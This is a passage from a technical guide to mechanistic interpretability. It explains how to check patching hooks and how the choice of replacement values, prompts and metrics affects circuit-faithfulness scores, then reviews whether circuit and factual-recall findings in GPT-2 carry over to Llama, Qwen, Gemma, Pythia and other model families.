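print((x + a + m - y).abs().max() / y.abs().max())
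```

The result should be close to zero. Dividing by the largest entry of $y$ is needed because some residual streams contain very large numbers. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring float32 numbers are $6 \times 10^{-5}$ apart, which is more than the normal limit for logits. If the MLP hook holds $r + m$ instead of $m$, as it appears to in the T5 mapping in pyvene's tutorial, the sum is too large by $r$ and the test fails clearly.

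The test can also fail because the block is unusual. IBM's Granite models multiply the attention and MLP outputs by a constant before adding them to the residual stream, so the plain sum is wrong even when the labels are correct. The researcher should then include the constant in the equation and decide whether "attention output" means the value before or after the multiplication.

The sum tests only reading. Two swaps test writing as well. One is the self-swap, which replaces an activation with itself and must leave the logits unchanged. In a full-state swap, the researcher replaces the residual stream at every position with the one from the source run, and the logits must equal the source's. The Spain and Italy prompts suit this test because both have five tokens in GPT-2:

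```python
def run_swapped(i, value):
    def write(resid, hook):
        return value
    return bridge.run_with_hooks(
        spain_ids, fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{i}.hook_out", write)])

for i in range(n_blocks):
    name = f"blocks.{i}.hook_out"
    own = run_swapped(i, spain_cache[name])
    full = run_swapped(i, italy_cache[name])
    print(i, (own - spain_logits).abs().max().item(),
             (full - italy_logits).abs().max().item())
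```

Both numbers should be zero, or no larger than the difference between two unmodified runs on the same machine. The essential test is the swap after the last block, when only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Swapping after earlier blocks also tests whether the later ones receive the new values. Gemma 3n is an exception because its later blocks receive further information about the tokens by a separate route. In that model, only the swap after the last block should reproduce the source's output, and it must include all the parallel residual streams.

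The tests catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Logit parity | Sum | Self-swap | Full-state swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MLP hook holds $r + m$ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The script uses `hidden_states[5]` as the output of block 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The hook never runs | Passes | No value to read | Passes | Fails |
| The swap reaches only the first prompt in a batch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
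| The attention and MLP labels are exchanged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last mistake goes undetected because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. In GPT-2 or Llama, a researcher can detect it by adding a random vector to the supposed attention output at one position. The MLP output of the same block must then change, because the MLP runs after attention. Adding a vector to the supposed MLP output must not change that block's attention output.

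This doesn't work in Pythia, where neither layer receives the other's output within the block. The researcher can instead replace an early token and check the first block's outputs at a later position. Only the attention output can change, because the MLP's input depends only on the token at its own position.

Experiments on single heads also need a test that the split into queries and keys is correct. For GPT-2, the researcher can recompute a head's attention weights from the tensors labelled as its queries and keys, and compare them with `attn.hook_pattern`. For Llama, the calculation has to include the model's rotation of the queries and keys, and pair each query head with its corresponding key head.

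## Replacement values, prompts and metrics that a definition must fix

Two teams can pass all of these tests on the same model and still report different effects for the same attention head, because the instruction "patch this head" does not specify the replacement value, the second prompt or the metric.

These choices matter most in research on circuits, which are sets of components and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace the activations outside it and check how much of the full model's behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They also retested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with " Mary". The original evaluation had measured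 its faithfulness at 87%. When they replaced connections instead of whole components, at the same token positions, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did.

### Zero, average, swapped and noised values

Suppose one number in an activation is 6 for Spain and 4 for Italy, and averages 5 over many countries. A researcher could replace it in the Spain run in several ways:

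| Replacement | New value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The country and everything the prompts have in common |
| Average over countries | 5 | The country |
| Value from the Italy run | 4 | Spain, with Italy in its place |
| Value from a run with noise on the country token | Varies | Depends on the size of the noise |

Miller and colleagues show why the choice of replacement value matters, using a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs only the token positions from the input. These are the same for every text, so swapping in values from another text leaves them unchanged, and the connection from the input to this head appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, so the connection then counts as part of the circuit.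 Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the zeroing version of the circuit, so the methods seemed to miss part of it. All three recovered the swapping version perfectly.

For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and with averages if it should only choose between names. Replacing activations with zeros also has different effects in different implementations, because folding value biases shifts the activations relative to zero.

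If the replacement value is an average, the definition must specify which prompts it is taken over and how many. The original study of the name circuit averaged activations at each position over about seven prompts per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they used more prompts. When the experiment is transferred to another model, the average must be computed from that model's activations on the same prompts.

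Noise is the most disruptive option. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT2-XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from replacement. In GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

One reason for the disagreement is that noise can disturb parts of the model that the experiment was not meant to change. GPT-2 small's name-mover heads normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the other name, the two names received 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back only 49% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 104% when they replaced the token instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend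 replacing tokens wherever possible.

### The contrasting prompt

The second prompt determines which information an experiment can detect. In the capitals example, one prompt names Spain and the other Italy, so the swap shows where the model carries the country. If the second prompt were "The language of Spain is", both prompts would name the same country, and the swap would show where the model carries the requested attribute instead.

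The choice of token to change has a similar effect in the name task. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the other name correct, they detected at most one of the three name movers using probability or logit difference as the metric. When they instead changed the first two names, which are the names the heads copy, almost all of their methods found all three.

For a transfer, researchers should therefore share the prompt pairs themselves. A description such as "we corrupted the names" would fit both experiments.

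### Restoring or corrupting, components or connections

Researchers can insert a corrupted value into a normal run or restore a normal value in a corrupted run. These are different tests. Suppose two heads, A and B, carry the country to the final position:

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the normal run | The answer survives | The answer disappears |
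| Restore A in the corrupted run | The answer returns | Nothing changes |

If Llama has more backup heads than GPT-2, corrupting one head at a time could show no effect in Llama even though each head carries the information. Restoring one head at a time would reveal these heads.

Another choice is between components, or nodes, and the connections between them, or edges. Replacing a head's output changes what every later part of the model receives. To change only the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the researcher replaces $u$'s contribution to the residual stream that $v$ reads:

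$$x_v \leftarrow x_v - u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{source}}$$

All other components still receive $u_{\text{base}}$. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level its discoverers used to define it, so a circuit defined as a list of edges should be tested at the edge level. If the list also specifies token positions, the test should use them. Replacing activations outside the name circuit at every position consistently gave lower scores than following the positions in its definition.

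### Noise scaled to the embeddings

Zhang and Nanda set the standard deviation of their noise to three times that of the token vectors, or embeddings. If a token vector's entries have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the noise has $3\sigma$, the original vector contributes about a tenth of the total variance. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is then about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 9\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

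Scaled noise is easier to compare between models than noise of a fixed size, but the result still depends on where the script adds it. Gemma 2 2B, for example, multiplies its token vectors by $\sqrt{2304} = 48$. If a script measures $\sigma$ in the stored embedding matrix and adds noise at the input of the first block, as the causal tracing script does, the noise is only a sixteenth of the standard deviation there. The original and noised vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.998, and the model will probably still recognise the subject. In GPT-2, the input of the first block also includes a position vector, which the embedding matrix does not contain.

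Even with the correct scale, a name that one tokenizer splits into three tokens receives three noise vectors instead of one. Researchers who must use noise can adjust it on separate prompts until the correct answer loses the same share of its probability in both models.

The size of the noise can also change which components seem important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise size from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits changed with it. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise size of around 0.2. A record should therefore include the noise size, where the script adds the noise, and the random seed.

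### Probability and logit difference

Probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it may miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt left the correct name with a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and they missed one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was only 0.0005, and they missed both. They still found both heads using the logit difference between the two names.

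The metric also affects where a fact seems to be located. When Zhang and Nanda replaced subjects in GPT2-XL's prompts, the effects at the subject's last token totaled 4.33 times those at its middle tokens if they measured probability, but only 1.22 times if they measured the logit difference.

They recommend the logit difference, which is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally. However, it can miss a change to a third answer. If a swap makes " Paris" the most likely word, the difference between " Rome" and " Madrid" might stay the same. Recording the probability of " Rome" as well would reveal the change.

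A raw logit difference is hard to compare between models. Adding 3 to it multiplies the odds of " Rome" over " Madrid" by about 20 in any model, but this may be half the distance between the two answers in one model and a tenth in another. Gemma 2's cap on its logits also compresses large differences. Dividing by the full distance between the two unmodified runs, as in the comparison of layers, puts the models on the same scale:

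$$E = \frac{D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}, \qquad D = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Madrid})$$

With invented values, the calculation could look like this:

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ for the Spain prompt | −3 | −8 |
| $D$ for the Italy prompt | 3 | 8 |
| $D$ after the swap | 0 | −2 |
| Raw effect | 3 | 6 |
| Normalised effect $E$ | 0.5 | 0.375 |

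The raw effect is twice as large in Llama, but the swap moves GPT-2 further towards the source's answer.

### Small denominators

The normalised effect becomes unstable when the two unmodified runs give nearly the same result. Suppose one prompt pair has a full distance of 4 and a swap effect of 2, while another has a full distance of 0.1 and a swap effect of 1. Their normalised effects are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25. Dividing the total effect by the total distance instead gives $3/4.1 = 0.73$.

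Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on some individual prompts. Averaging the percentages across prompts gave a substantially higher score than the original study's method, which averaged the logit differences first.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such outliers to the denominator. They measured error as the distance of a circuit's normalised score from 1, in a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. For one prompt, the error rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 after they added more edges. The largest errors came from prompts on which the full model barely distinguished the two verb forms. Without normalisation, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

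Averaging before dividing is safer, although it gives more weight to prompts with a large distance and fails if the average distance is close to zero. A comparison across families should use only prompts that every model answers correctly and with at least a minimum distance, which researchers set before they look at the swap results. Publishing the numerator and denominator alongside the score would let readers check whether a high score comes from a large effect or a small distance.

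### Samples and settings in circuit discovery

Testing every edge of a large model separately takes too many forward passes, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the gradient of the metric. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $K$ steps on the way from one prompt's input to the other's:

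$$S = (a_{\text{end}} - a_{\text{start}}) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $M$ is the metric and $x^k$ is the input at step $k$. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Méloux and colleagues found that effects vary a lot between prompts even when computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its average. When the effect was approximated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

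They then ran EAP-IG on resampled data for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On 100 datasets drawn with replacement from the original prompts, the index averaged 0.561. At this level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Results were less stable for Llama than for GPT-2.

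New datasets from the same generator gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Surprisingly, both are higher than the result from drawing the original prompts with replacement, even though new datasets also contain different prompts. Drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so reduced variety may explain part of the gap. The averages also cover different tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

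Settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama model on a task about predicting a later year, and changed both the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges, and their Jaccard index of 0.086 means that they shared only three. Yet their predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a low error does not show that a circuit is the only one that fits.

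In the name task, two settings selected the same six edges in this Llama model, but the error was 69% when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts and 82% when they were averages for each position. The difference presumably comes from the replacement values.

Better estimates can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step:

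$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k) \cdot (a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

In two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits from four random sets of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

Changing the sentence template can also change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each verb prompt in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues got stable results for paraphrases, but they averaged over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and an average can stay stable even when it combines two mechanisms. If a transfer uses new templates because the old ones don't suit the new tokenizer, a different circuit may reflect the templates rather than the change of model, so the original model needs to run on the new templates too.

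Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and, tentatively, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. The same resampling can give an uncertainty range for a single swap. For the Spain and Italy record, the additional entries could be:

```yaml
contrast: country token only; same template
direction: source value into base run
level: component
metric:
  quantity: logit(" Rome") - logit(" Madrid")
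  normalisation: mean effect / mean distance
  minimum_distance: <value, set in advance>
sampling:
  prompt_pairs: <file>
  selection_seed: <number>
  resamples: 100
```

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes many of these choices for its users. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt is paired with fixed contrasting prompts, and every name in the name task is a single token in all four models. MIB leaves out combinations of model and task where the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small, for example, answered only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

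The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of increasing size. It replaces everything outside the circuit $C$ with values from the contrasting prompt and calculates

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with everything replaced. If these values are 3 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and −2 for the empty circuit, $f$ is $5/6$, or 83%. The formula in the original name-circuit study omits the empty circuit and would give 75%, so two papers can report different "faithfulness" for identical logits.

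The benchmark combines the values of $f$ into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and a higher value is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the best value is 0. These are the distances for the name task:

| Method and replacement during the search | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
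|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG with contrasting prompts was the best method overall. Searches that used contrasting prompts had an advantage because the final test used them too. The low distances in all four models show that the method works in each family, but the scores do not measure how the circuits compare with one another.

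In the other track, researchers look for a variable such as the position of the right answer in a list. They submit a location and a way of transforming the activation there, and the benchmark checks whether interchange interventions change the model's answer as predicted. Distributed alignment search did best. For answer position in the science questions, it averaged 76% across Gemma's layers, compared with 63% for selected dimensions of the original vector and 54% for features from a sparse autoencoder.

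The search for a "carry the one" variable in addition had poor results, with distributed alignment search averaging 31% in Gemma and 54% in Llama. *MIB* says the likely reason for the difference is that Llama reads a multi-digit number as one token while Gemma splits it into digits. Fixing the prompts doesn't remove such differences, because each model still uses its own tokenizer.

### Later results on the benchmark

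*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark, in which four teams submitted ten methods. One team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. Together with other changes to edge selection, this reduced the distance for the name task in Qwen from EAP-IG's 0.02 to 0.01. But for the colour questions in Llama, the same method scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. A method that improves results in one family therefore still needs testing in others.

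Another team averaged the scores from several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A value above 1 means that, on average, the circuits favour the right answer more than the full model does. This can happen when they leave out heads that work against that answer. Such circuits help find components that contribute to a task, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

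The two scores can also come from different circuits. The definitions imply that CMD is at least $|\text{CPR} - 1|$ for any one series of circuits. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the name task in Gemma, so no single series can have produced both.

In the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, and the average score for a city's continent in Llama rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible transformation may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for further controls. Because of this risk, a high score in a second model family is weaker evidence that the two families represent the variable in the same way.

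## Which findings held when experiments were repeated on other model families

Running the same intervention on two model families is the most direct way to find out whether they work alike. Researchers have done this for factual recall, for vectors that carry a task, and for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict names. If a result disappears in the second family, the models may work differently, or the experiment may have been adapted incorrectly.

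### Factual recall in GPT, Llama and Qwen

The causal tracing experiment by Meng and colleagues, which pyvene's developers rebuilt for GPT2-XL, located factual recall in GPT models at the last token of the subject, mainly in early and middle MLP layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated it on 17 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including some Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate its R1 model. They tested each model on 100 facts it completed correctly, adding noise to the subject and then restoring activations one at a time. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs had the clearest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in the 1.5B model this effect was larger than that of restoring MLP outputs.

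They then ran a severing test. It starts from a run in which a restored state has brought the answer back, replaces the output of either attention or the MLP with its corrupted value, and measures how much of the recovery disappears. In the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated, the losses were:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
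| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen looks much like Llama, but a knockout test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues set the outputs of one module to zero at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens still fitted the subject. Zeroing attention outputs in early layers substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models.

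The researchers trust the knockout more, and attribute the severing result to information taking other routes around a blocked attention layer. But early attention in Qwen could instead supply the MLPs with a clean version of the subject, from which the MLPs retrieve the fact. This would explain all three results: restoring attention would bring back the answer, zeroing it would impair recall, and severing the MLPs would undo the recovery. The tests therefore support a larger role for early attention in Qwen, but don't establish that Qwen stores facts there.

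The knockout also removes different amounts from each model. Its five-layer window covers 10% of the layers in GPT2-XL, 18% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 31% in Llama 3.2 1B. Zeroing an attention output also removes the constant from value biases, which Qwen has and Llama lacks. Replacing attention outputs with their averages instead of zeros, and scaling the window to each model's depth, would make the comparison fairer.

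Choe and colleagues tested whether tokenization or architecture could explain the Qwen result. Qwen's tokenizer might split names into more tokens, leaving attention more to combine, so they repeated the tracing with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. The difference remained. They also compared MLP width, number of heads, vocabulary size and the use of grouped-query attention, but none of these distinguished the Qwen models from the others. For example, Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention like Qwen, but its results resemble those of GPT2-XL.

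A software fault is harder to exclude. The code reproduced the known pattern in GPT2-XL, so it works on the original model, but the team does not report a self-swap or a similar test of the hooks on Qwen. DeepSeek's fine-tuned models mostly behaved like the models they came from, but this does not establish that the difference is in the weights, because DeepSeek's Qwen models use the same architecture code as Qwen and a misplaced hook would have affected both.

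*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), by another team, reports causal tracing in four models, with noise scaled by the same rule. One was Qwen, and another was Dream, which starts from Qwen's weights but fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. All four had the early MLP site at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also had an early attention contribution, but it was secondary. These results make it less likely that a coding error caused the attention effect in the earlier study, and suggest that the effect is less important than that study reported.

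Results also varied within model families. GPT-2 Large showed a strong early attention effect, unlike the smaller GPT-2 models. Llama 3.2 3B lost more from blocked attention than from blocked MLPs, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who tested only Llama 3.2 3B could have reported that Llama and Qwen agree.

### Factual recall in diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

The early MLP site also appears in models much less like GPT-2. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts causal tracing to LLaDA-8B, another model that fills in masked tokens. The researchers hid the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. Restoring only the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 gave a recovery of 0.917, compared with 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. Restoring attention outputs never gave more than 0.389. The pattern also held in Dream-7B.

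In mixture-of-experts models, findings about which layer matters transfer more easily than findings about which expert matters. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model with Mixtral. The researchers chose a layer in each model using one set of facts, and restoring that layer helped on new facts in both models. In Qwen3, restoring a single expert in layer 44 beat restoring a control expert with a similar router weight by 0.459, and by 0.188 after both changes were scaled to the same size. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did slightly worse than its control, with a difference of −0.062 after scaling, but restoring all the experts the router had picked reproduced the layer's effect.

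These controls make the difference between Qwen3 and Mixtral more convincing. The Qwen3 expert could have stood out because of a larger router weight or a larger change to the activation, but the researchers ruled out both. Restoring whole layers succeeded in Mixtral, which shows that the intervention took effect in that model. The researchers did not isolate the cause of the difference, and the two models differ in much more than their experts.

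A mechanism found with text prompts can be absent when the information comes from an image, even in a model built on an existing language model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that all the language models tested had an early site at the subject and a later one at the end of the prompt. When the subject was shown in an image, the LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, used only the later site. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used both. Researchers who repeat an experiment on a model that accepts images therefore need to test text and image prompts separately.

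### Function vectors and task vectors

If a prompt contains examples such as "Italy → Rome", a model can infer the task and complete "Spain →" with " Madrid". Todd and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a small number of attention heads carry the task. Their function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs over prompts with examples, and adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues (2023) is a hidden state from a prompt with examples, which overwrites the state in a prompt without them:

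$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \sum_{j \in A_n} \bar{a}_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h_{\text{examples}}$$

Here $A_n$ is the set of $n$ chosen heads, $\bar{a}_j$ the average output of head $j$, and $\lambda$ the strength.

Both original studies covered only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included capitals, antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared the accuracy that a vector produced with the model's accuracy after five examples, and counted how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of it:

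| Share of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The results in the first two rows differ only because of the settings. With the original strength and a few heads, most combinations fail to reach half of the five-example accuracy, so a researcher could easily conclude that most models lack function vectors. Many of these combinations do reach that threshold after a search over eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer.

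For a model with 32 layers, Da Silva and colleagues searched up to 2,048 combinations and took the best score, apparently on the same 50 word pairs as for the final result, so their success rates are probably too high. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this search, with 24% of combinations staying below half of the five-example accuracy.

The claim that a small number of heads produce the behaviour held up less well than the behaviour itself. In the original study, results for GPT-J levelled off after ten heads. The function vector for capitals also worked in Mistral 7B v0.3, but it had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads and kept improving up to 512, so the mechanism there is hardly localised.

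Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern separating successful from unsuccessful models in vocabulary size, number of key and value heads, activation function or other architectural features. They could not control for training data, so the cause is still unknown. They also left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector tests because different versions of Hugging Face's library handle caching and tokenization differently.

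They also found that part of one original result came from how it was scored. DoLa, a method that picks words by comparing the predictions of late and early layers, had reportedly raised the first Llama 7B's truthfulness score from 0.41 to 0.64. The calculation had omitted a softmax, and with the softmax included, the score rose only to 0.52. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.44 in Llama 2 7B and did not change in Llama 3 8B. The lack of an effect in the newer models seems real, but comparing them with the published 0.64 would exaggerate how much they differ from the first Llama.

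Attention heads can be important in a model even if the vector built from them does not steer it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that function-vector heads contribute more to learning from examples than induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. That evidence comes from ablation, which tests whether a model needs the heads. Adding a function vector tests whether the heads' average output is enough for the model to do the task without examples. The ablation result could therefore hold in a model family where steering fails.

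### Mechanisms found again by their function

Two other experiments on learning from examples transferred with fewer problems. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in Qwen2.5 that identify which of several hidden contexts a sequence comes from. The researchers repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. In each model, they ablated heads whose activations let them decode the context with more than 85% accuracy, and ablated random heads as a control. All four models had such heads and depended on them for the task.

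*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. The researchers traced the "add one" step to three groups of attention heads. Using path patching, they also found all three groups in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.1, though two heads in Mistral gave weaker and less consistent signals.

In both experiments, the researchers searched for the heads separately in each model, so the results show that a type of component recurs but give little indication of where to expect it. The 85% threshold is especially useful because another team can apply it to a new family without having to judge which heads look similar enough.

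### The name circuit in Pythia

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is the standard example of a circuit in a language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small chooses the right name in about 80% of prompts. Wang and colleagues described three steps in the circuit. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from that name, and name mover heads copy the other name.

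In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find circuits and path patching to measure how much each step depended on the expected heads. Across model sizes and training checkpoints, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of a step's effect, and for the last step they accounted for more than 70%. The name movers also appeared at a similar point in training in all sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

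The individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task in the same three steps. A list of heads may therefore be out of date for a later checkpoint of the same model, even though the description of the algorithm still applies. Pythia 160M also lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name.

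Copy suppression heads occur in both GPT-2 small and Pythia but have opposite effects. These heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they suppress the right name and hurt performance, but in Pythia they suppress the wrong name and improve it. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already likely when these heads act, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Ablating the heads would therefore have effects with opposite signs in the two models, which a researcher might mistake for a sign error in the code.

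All Pythia models share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data, so these cannot explain the differences between sizes. As Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, the agreement between sizes doesn't show that the circuit exists in other families, for the same reason.

### The name circuit in Llama, Gemma and Qwen

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the question to three GPT-2 models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The researchers looked for directions in each model's activations instead of matching heads. They sought a small set of directions that controls the choice of name, then tested it on sentence frames and names not used in the search. In the main experiment, every prompt began with a start token, which removed one common difference between the models' inputs.

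At the last position, changing the activation along the chosen set of directions reversed the answer in all six models. The scores were close to 0, where 1 means the intervention leaves the answers unchanged. With only one direction, the best methods scored about 0.36 in GPT-2 small and more than 0.94 in the other five models. A single-direction experiment designed for GPT-2 small would therefore seem to fail in the other five, including the larger GPT-2s, even though a set of directions works in all of them.

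The number of directions needed also varied between models. When the researchers removed the directions at two positions instead of reversing them, performance fell close to guessing with 48 directions removed at each position in Llama 3.1, 64 in Qwen2.5 and 128 in Gemma 2. All six models have a compact representation of the answer, but its size differs, and the experiment does not show that the same types of heads produce it.

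Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, ran one circuit search on six families with TransformerLens. They tested each circuit by patching and by setting everything outside it to zero, and compared it with a random circuit of the same size. For the name task, where 1 is the full model's performance, the results were:

| Model | Patching | Zeroing the rest | Compared with a random circuit |
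|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 times as good |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | Random circuit had no positive score |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 times |

The patching scores suggest that the search transfers to every family. But the Gemma 2 circuit keeps only a quarter of the behaviour when the rest of the model is set to zero, which is barely better than a random circuit. The low score could be due to the search, the model or the harshness of zeroing.

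A comparison between families has to examine the circuits' components as well as their scores, because high scores in both families would not show that the circuits match. In GPT-2 small, one search method produced a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 in the two tests. Most of its top 15 components were MLPs, and none was among the 15 heads usually credited with the task.

Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama were 52% to 82% similar in structure. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code and found circuits for the same programming concepts in both, but at different depths and built up differently across the layers. With only two models, the study could not separate the effects of architecture, training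 data and random initialisation.

### One head in Qwen and one head in Pythia

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 at three sizes each, removing attention heads one after another until a task lost 80% of its performance. Qwen2.5 reached that point after far fewer removals. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, which he says concentrates circuits in one or two heads.

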